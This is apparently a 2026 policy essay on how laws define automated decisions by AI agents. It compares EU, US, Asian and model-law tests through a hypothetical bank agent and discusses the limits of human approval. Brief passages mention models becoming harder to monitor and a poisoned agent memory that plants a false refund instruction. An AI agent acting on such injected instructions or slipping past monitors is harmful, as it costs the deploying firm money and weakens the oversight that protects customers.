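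A more serious difficulty is that classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. The provider of a general office agent can state that it isn't for hiring, and a manager can still ask it to rank 400 job applicants. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes responsible as the provider. The law therefore still applies, but responsibility falls on the manager's employer, which may not know it has become a provider and can't easily test or document a model it didn't build.

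### Oversight as a duty

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. An approval prompt might help a provider comply, but it is poor evidence of effective oversight if people accept it by reflex.

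Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Where this rule would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

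A second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both are inattentive. Matching faces is a different task from checking commands, but suppose each reviewer caught 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25 percent. In practice they would probably tend to miss the same errors, so the combined figure would be lower.

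The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028.

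| Provision | Trigger or duty | Does a user's approval matter? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1), what an AI system is | Trigger | No | February 2025 |
| Article 6(2) and Annex III, high-risk uses | Trigger | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 6(3), minor tasks | Exception to that trigger | Only as evidence that the machine's task is small | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Duty | Yes, but approval alone may not be enough | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
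| Article 51, models with systemic risk | Trigger | No | August 2025 |

Until December 2027, a European company whose agent screens job applicants has no duty under Article 14 of the AI Act to make sure that the recruiter's approval is meaningful. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to such a company, but a decision may fall outside that article because a recruiter approved it.

### Laws about the model, whoever clicks

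The last row of the table covers laws that regulate the developers of the most powerful models. In the EU, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. It says the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so designation is partly a capability test.

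California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its thresholds by computing power and company size.

None of these thresholds depends on what a user does. They apply to the model before anyone has built an agent on it, so a developer can't avoid them by adding an approval prompt. But they have other weaknesses. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. And as training becomes more efficient, a model below both may be able to do what only larger ones could do before.

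California's law does consider human involvement in the duties it imposes. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an agent broke into a hospital's network after its user had clicked "approve" forty times without reading, the developer could argue that a human had supervised it. A regulator could reasonably reply that the supervision wasn't "meaningful". Even if the developer won that argument, the rest of the law would still apply to it.

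These laws offer little to people affected by an agent's decisions. They bind developers and address disasters, such as attacks that kill dozens of people. They don't entitle a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's AI agent to notice or an appeal.

### A definition from 1999

American contract law has dealt with software agents since at least 1999. That year's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual".

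This looks like a presence test, since a program that acts only after a person's review seems to fall outside it. But the words "in whole or in part" complicate that reading. The office manager reviewed the price of the paper, but not the choice of shop or the monthly deliveries, so her agent arguably acted partly without review.

The answer makes little difference here. The Act's drafters wanted contracts to be valid even when no person looked at them, and two programs can form a binding contract without anyone knowing. If the manager did review the order, ordinary contract law binds her as well. Her company is committed either way, so it gains nothing by claiming that a person approved the order.

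A confirmation screen does matter in another part of the same law. Under certain conditions, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. A web shop that shows buyers a "Please check your order" page can therefore usually hold them to their orders, even if few read it. The provision concerns an error by an individual, and if the manager's own agent typed 40 boxes instead of 4 and she clicked without noticing, it is unclear whose error that was.

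### Guidance written for agents

Several governments published guidance specifically about AI agents in 2026. On 1 May, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand recommended human approval for higher-risk actions, along with narrow permissions and thorough logging, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and regulators in Britain and Spain have also published notes on agents (Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*).

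Chinese authorities followed on 8 May with guidelines meant to regulate and promote AI agents (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines separate decisions that only users may make, decisions that need a user's authorisation and decisions that an agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over decisions an agent makes alone, and agents must not go beyond what users have authorised.

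The guidelines don't specify which decisions belong in which group, or how broad an authorisation may be. "Pay this invoice" and "handle my finances" are both authorisations. If the second is valid, nearly everything the agent does with the money is within its authority, and the middle group could be reduced to a single approval given on the first day.

Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated on 20 May, goes into more detail about approval. It recommends that organisations choose checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person, such as before irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the people at those checkpoints still pay attention. The new version adds monitoring of how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. The framework also favours having the surrounding software enforce approvals over instructing the agent to ask first, because an agent may "forget"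 an instruction.

One company in the framework, Dayos, sorts requests to its IT help desk by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | Resetting a password | The employee who asked for it |
| 30 percent | Repairing a failed connection between systems | A qualified engineer, who reads the agent's diagnosis first |
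| 10 percent | Changing security settings | Nobody, because the agent may not do it |

Dayos calls the first group "fully automated", although the employee confirms what the agent proposes. The label seems right, because the employee isn't there to check the agent for the company. She wants a working password and can tell whether she has one. A reviewer checks the agent by auditing a sample of these cases every two weeks. Most people who click "approve" for a consumer agent are in the employee's position, since they are its customers and nobody has trained or paid them to supervise it.

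As Hogan Lovells points out, neither the Chinese nor the Singaporean text is binding, so a company can ignore both without breaking the law. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Grading agents by what the user does

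A law could grade agents by how often they ask for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and uses the agent for help. A consultant answers questions about what she wants while the agent leads. An observer can only watch and, if necessary, stop the agent.

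"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A developer could keep a user in charge of a highly capable model, or let a mediocre one run unattended. The paper also suggests that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

The approver role is the fourth of five levels of agent autonomy, so someone who only approves is using one of the most autonomous kinds of agent. A presence test would still treat her as the person who decides.

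Singapore's framework cites this proposal and uses four similar levels, which show how much depends on the frequency of the prompts.

| Singapore's level | When the agent needs approval | Reordering the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | For every action | The manager approves each search and each page of the form |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps | She approves the shop, and later the payment |
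| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or after a failure | The agent asks only if the order exceeds 1,000 dollars |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never | She can read a log afterwards |

The arrangement in the first row looks like the strictest control, but it also produces the most prompts, and Anthropic's testers noticed least after they had seen 50 prompts. A manager who clicks through 80 prompts may supervise the agent less than one who answers two. A law that rewarded companies for the first arrangement could therefore make oversight worse.

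Another objection is that the user's role doesn't show what the agent can access. An unsupervised agent that can only read a calendar is much less dangerous than one that asks before making large payments but has the password to the company's bank account. IMDA therefore assesses the range of an agent's possible actions separately from its autonomy. This is compatible with the proposal, since Feng, McDonald and Zhang also separate the two. But it means that an autonomy level alone would be a poor trigger.

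Certificates would have the same weakness as the SAE levels for cars, because they would describe the role the designer planned for the user. In Claude Code, for example, the user can turn approval prompts on or off with a keyboard shortcut, and it remains the same product. A certificate could impose a real constraint by limiting which settings the developer offers, but it couldn't make users read what they approve.

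## How would each test classify the same AI agent?

At a hypothetical bank, an AI agent handles 2,000 customer requests a day. About 1,800 customers want a refund, such as a returned late fee, and 200 want a higher credit limit. The agent reads each customer's history and shows an employee a short summary with a proposed answer. She can reject the proposal, and nothing happens until she clicks "approve". In an eight-hour day, she has an average of 14.4 seconds for each request.

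Suppose five laws apply to this bank, one for each type of test. The presence test is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers a decision "based solely on automated processing", as quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). That phrase is taken literally here, although European regulators reject the literal reading. The quality test is the British phrase "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The influence test is Colorado's phrase "materially influence", and the function test is the EU's definition of algorithmic trading.

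The capability test comes from contract law. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can adopt. It covers computer systems used to form or perform contracts if they are "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a person.

In the table, "inside" means that the law covers the agent's decisions.

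| Test | Credit limits | Refunds | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (GDPR, read literally) | Outside | Outside | A person clicked on every case |
| Quality (Britain) | Probably inside | Uncertain | 14.4 seconds is very short for a credit file, but a small refund may not matter enough to count |
| Influence (Colorado) | Inside | Uncertain | The agent's proposal shapes the answer, but the act leaves out routine decisions |
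| Function (EU trading rules) | Outside | Outside | Neither is an order to buy or sell a financial instrument |
| Capability (UN model law) | Inside | Inside | The agent could answer customers without the employee, and both kinds of answer concern their contracts |

### What the regulators would need to know

A regulator needs only a log showing that the employee clicked on every case to apply the presence test, and only a description of the software's tasks to apply the trading definition. The British regulator would have to do much more work than that.

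The regulator would have to check the employee's training, which its draft guidance requires, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. She can change each decision before it takes effect, but whether she uses that power depends partly on how she divides her day. If she spends five seconds on each refund, she finishes them in two and a half hours and has 99 seconds for each credit limit. The average of 14.4 seconds per case doesn't show this difference, so the regulator needs to know how long she spends on each case.

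It also matters whether she saw the customer's records or only the agent's summary. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when military agents combine intelligence data, they can make human judgment at that stage "ineffectual and vacuous", because the agent has already interpreted the evidence. The bank's agent might write that a customer missed two payments but leave out that the bank's own system failed on both days. The employee could study that summary for ten minutes without finding the mistake.

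It is uncertain whether the British rules cover refund decisions, because the ICO applies them only to significant decisions. Losing a 6-euro fee hardly qualifies, but being refused a 900-euro refund could leave someone unable to pay the rent. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance uses a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that affects some people much more than others. In the draft, the ICO encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can accurately tell who will be seriously affected.

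In Colorado, the regulator would have to show that the agent's proposal was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. That should be easy to show for credit limits, no matter how carefully the employee reviews them.

Colorado's act excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, but only if they don't materially influence things like access to a service or its price. Refunding a fee arguably changes the price. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, so the bank might argue that it doesn't apply because the agent refuses refunds when it suspects fraud.

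An inspector could apply the capability test by switching off the approval step in a copy of the system and seeing whether the agent completes a request. The bank might object that review is "necessary" because its payment software rejects anything the employee hasn't approved. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law makes that argument difficult, because it explains that the word "necessary" is there so that human oversight alone doesn't take a system outside the definition.

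However, a bank has little reason to escape a law that mainly makes its contracts valid, as the American act of 1999 does. The model law also attributes the agent's actions to whoever uses the agent, even if the outcome was unexpected. If a law that restricted what the bank could do used the same definition, the bank might argue much more creatively that the definition didn't cover its agent.

### Changing one fact at a time

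The next table shows what happens to the credit limit decisions if the bank changes the employee's role.

| The employee's role | Presence | Quality | Influence | Function | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each case | Outside | Probably inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Approves batches of 50 | Outside | Probably inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Reviews a 5 percent sample afterwards | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
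| Approves a plan whose 40 steps the agent chooses later | Uncertain | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| None, because a second AI checks the first | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

The influence, function and capability results hold throughout, because the agent always shapes the answer, does the same work and could do it alone.

With batches of 50, the employee has 12 minutes per batch, which is still 14.4 seconds per case. The effect of batching depends mainly on whether she can remove a single case. If she can, batches may even help her, since she might notice that the agent refused one of 50 nearly identical requests. If she can't, she has to reject 49 good answers to stop a bad one, and the British test would cover the decisions more clearly. The presence test still excludes all the decisions, though one click now decides 50 people's requests.

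If she reviews only a 5 percent sample, she checks 100 cases a day and has almost five minutes for each. Because the answers now go out before anyone sees them, the agent's decisions move inside the definition under the presence test and fall more clearly inside it under the quality test.

Yet the sample may well be the better check, even though it is worse for a customer with an unusual problem, whose case has a 95 percent chance of not being looked at. If the agent makes the same mistake with 50 customers a day, the sample has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the employee has time to notice what went wrong. But a bank worried about a presence test would have a reason to keep the 2,000 clicks.

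Now suppose she approves a plan on Monday to deal with complaints about credit limits. The agent then chooses 40 steps, including which customers get a higher limit and how much higher. The bank could say the decisions aren't "solely" automated because she approved the plan. But somebody approves the installation of every automated system, so if that were enough, no decision would be solely automated.

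*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for ExxonMobil that puts these arrangements on different levels. At the third level, people supervise the agent's actions, and the agent needs approval for any action it can't reverse or otherwise make safe. At the fourth, people set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual actions. Failures at the fourth level come more often from a badly specified goal than from a mistake in carrying it out, so the employee would need to be good at writing instructions rather than checking cases.

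A plan that named the 40 customers and their new limits would be different, because approving it would amount to approving a batch. The Geneva text on weapons similarly distinguishes a commander who picks out a particular formation from one who names only a type of target.

If a second AI replaces the employee, the decisions count as automated under the presence test, and clearly do under the quality test. The change might also reduce mistakes, since Anthropic's automatic checker stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But the checker also has to interpret the evidence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* leaves open whether it is enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents.

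A careless definition could also let the checker count as the approver. Feng and colleagues, whose five levels depend on the user's role, define a user as "an entity, human or AI". That definition suits systems in which agents work for each other. But if a law copied the scale and this definition, the bank could claim that its agent had an approver and was therefore not fully autonomous. The law would have to specify that the approver must be a person.

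The bank could also combine the two. If the checker passed on only 60 doubtful cases a day, the employee would have eight minutes for each. Those 60 might be human decisions under the British test, while the other 1,940 would be automated. A regulator would then have to classify each decision, not the agent as a whole.

### Borrowing from driving, weapons and trading

Several researchers have tried to adapt definitions from these fields to agents, most often from driving. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels modelled on British law for self-driving cars. Under this scheme, the developer takes on more of the liability for harm as the user's control shrinks. That seems fair to people like the bank's employee, who can't control much in 14.4 seconds.

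The brief acknowledges that agents differ from cars in important ways. Driving is a fairly bounded activity, and a British self-driving car needs official authorisation, but no comparable system exists for agents. A user who knows she won't be liable may also be careless about what she lets an agent do. And nobody has yet identified the agent equivalents of steering, accelerating and braking.

Interface also expects that developers who face more liability at the highest level will prefer agents with controls such as "user approvals for financial transactions". The bank requires such approvals, but they do very little. Interface holds that liability should follow real control, but to apply that principle, a court would have to examine how the employee works, as it would under a quality test.

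Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE levels directly. They argue that without levels, governments may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps for others. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, level 1 on their scale covers a single automated task and level 2 covers a range of tasks. The bank's agent does only two kinds of task, so it might rank low even though it affects 2,000 people a day.

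*Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on weapons and applies it to AI in general. Its main argument is that responsibility becomes unclear if people give up control completely. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* discusses the objection that human judgment during development and testing may be enough control. If so, the bank could test its agent thoroughly and then remove the employee, which would leave customers with nobody to notice a new problem later.

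Trading has contributed more safeguards than definitions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that trading agents have explicit risk limits, independent monitoring and records that investigators can use. The bank could similarly cap the total value of refunds per day and have the system stop automatically at that limit.

A cap would not catch everything. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that agents keep memories that shape later orders, and that someone could corrupt those memories without setting off risk controls. If an agent's memory contained a false instruction to refund anyone who mentioned the ombudsman, the agent could pay out hundreds of small refunds without exceeding the cap.

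The same survey reports that American guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. A bank could therefore move outside the guidance by replacing an old scoring formula with an agent. California avoided this gap. When a commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI to claim an exemption, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that its rules cover any technology that does the work described in the definition.

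### Capability needs a second limit

It is hard to avoid a capability test by adding a person, but a general-purpose agent would meet the test in nearly everything it did. For the bank's agent, that might include booking meeting rooms and sorting the post. UNCITRAL's definition covers even simple rule-based programs, but it is manageable because the model law applies only to contracts.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a purer capability test, in which regulators would measure an agent's "agency" directly with probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity. The paper hypothesises that probes could also reduce agency. Adding an approval button couldn't change the measurement. But risk also depends on where people use a system and how much control they keep, as Interface argues in its criticism of capability tests in general.

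Zheng and colleagues separate what an agent can do from what it has permission to do. Companies already do this with employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval. The distinction is sensible for running a company, but permission would be a poor test for whether a law applies, because the bank sets the permission and could simply record the agent as "supervised".

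In their framework, it also matters whether people can reverse an action. A programming agent's changes to stored code are usually reversible, while commands to a chemical plant are not. The bank can correct a wrongly refused credit limit the next day, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. A law meant to protect customers should therefore define reversibility by what the customer can undo.

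Limiting a law to large harms has a different weakness, because small harms can add up. Suppose the law covered only decisions worth more than 500 euros. If the agent wrongly refused a tenth of the refunds, and these averaged 45 euros, customers would lose 8,100 euros a day even if no single decision reached the threshold. The law would also have to count total losses, much as a trading firm needs a limit on a whole basket of orders.

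### A list of consequential actions

A function test needs a list of tasks, and nobody can list everything an open-ended agent might do. It is more realistic to list the actions that matter most to other people.

| Action | Example at the bank | What a narrow wording could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Sending a refund | Fifty small payments in place of one large one |
| Contracting | Raising a credit limit | Terms that the agent writes and a person signs unread |
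| Deleting | Erasing a complaint | Moving the complaint to a folder nobody opens |
| Publishing or sending | Emailing 2,000 customers | Drafts that a person sends with one click |
| Refusing | Turning down a request | A request that the agent never answers |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a paper on agents' security, warns that a single malicious instruction could lead an agent to contact large numbers of people, delete data or misuse passwords. Refusals are easier to overlook, because an agent that refuses a refund doesn't pay, sign or delete anything. Yet refusals do the most harm to people who apply for loans and jobs. UNCITRAL's guide sets a useful precedent by treating an insurer's automated rejection of a claim as an action.

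The list would also need a rule for deciding who performed the action. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes an agent that sends an email from one that saves a draft, which leaves a person in control. This distinction is reasonable for one email, but less so for 2,000 drafts that the employee selects and sends together.

The trading rules suggest a better approach. A law could cover a payment if software determined the amount, the recipient or the date, regardless of who pressed the button. Such a law would cover all the bank's refunds, and none of the changes to the employee's role would alter that.

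Such a law would also cover ordinary payroll software, which calculates every salary. Deleting a duplicate file is also much less serious than deleting the only record of a complaint. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may have difficulty identifying which actions are consequential. A fixed list would make this easier, but only by ignoring such differences.

Legislators could add exceptions, but companies would usually be the first to interpret them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act can be ill-suited to agents, partly because it relies on industry self-regulation. A broad list with light duties, such as recording each action, would need fewer exceptions.

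### Rules that apply whoever decides

A duty to give reasons for every refusal would apply to the bank whatever role it gave the employee. US lenders already have such a duty under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Colorado's act accepts the federal notice if it contains the information the state requires. UNCITRAL also wanted to avoid "dual regimes", in which a contract's legal requirements depend on whether a person was involved.

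Such a rule would mostly burden people who work by hand. The bank's agent can add a paragraph of reasons to every refusal for almost nothing. At a small credit union, a clerk who refuses 40 requests a day would lose two hours if each explanation took three minutes. The rule might therefore encourage the credit union to buy an agent. Legislators could reduce the burden by exempting small refunds or accepting a short standard form, though a standard form would tell the customer less.

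As a compromise, Canada's rules for federal agencies cover any system that "assists or replaces" a human decision maker's judgment, but add no duties for a clerk who works without one. *Law at the Speed of AI* says this wording may extend to AI agents. If the invented bank were a federal agency, the rules would probably cover its agent in every version of the example, including the one in which the employee reads every file properly.
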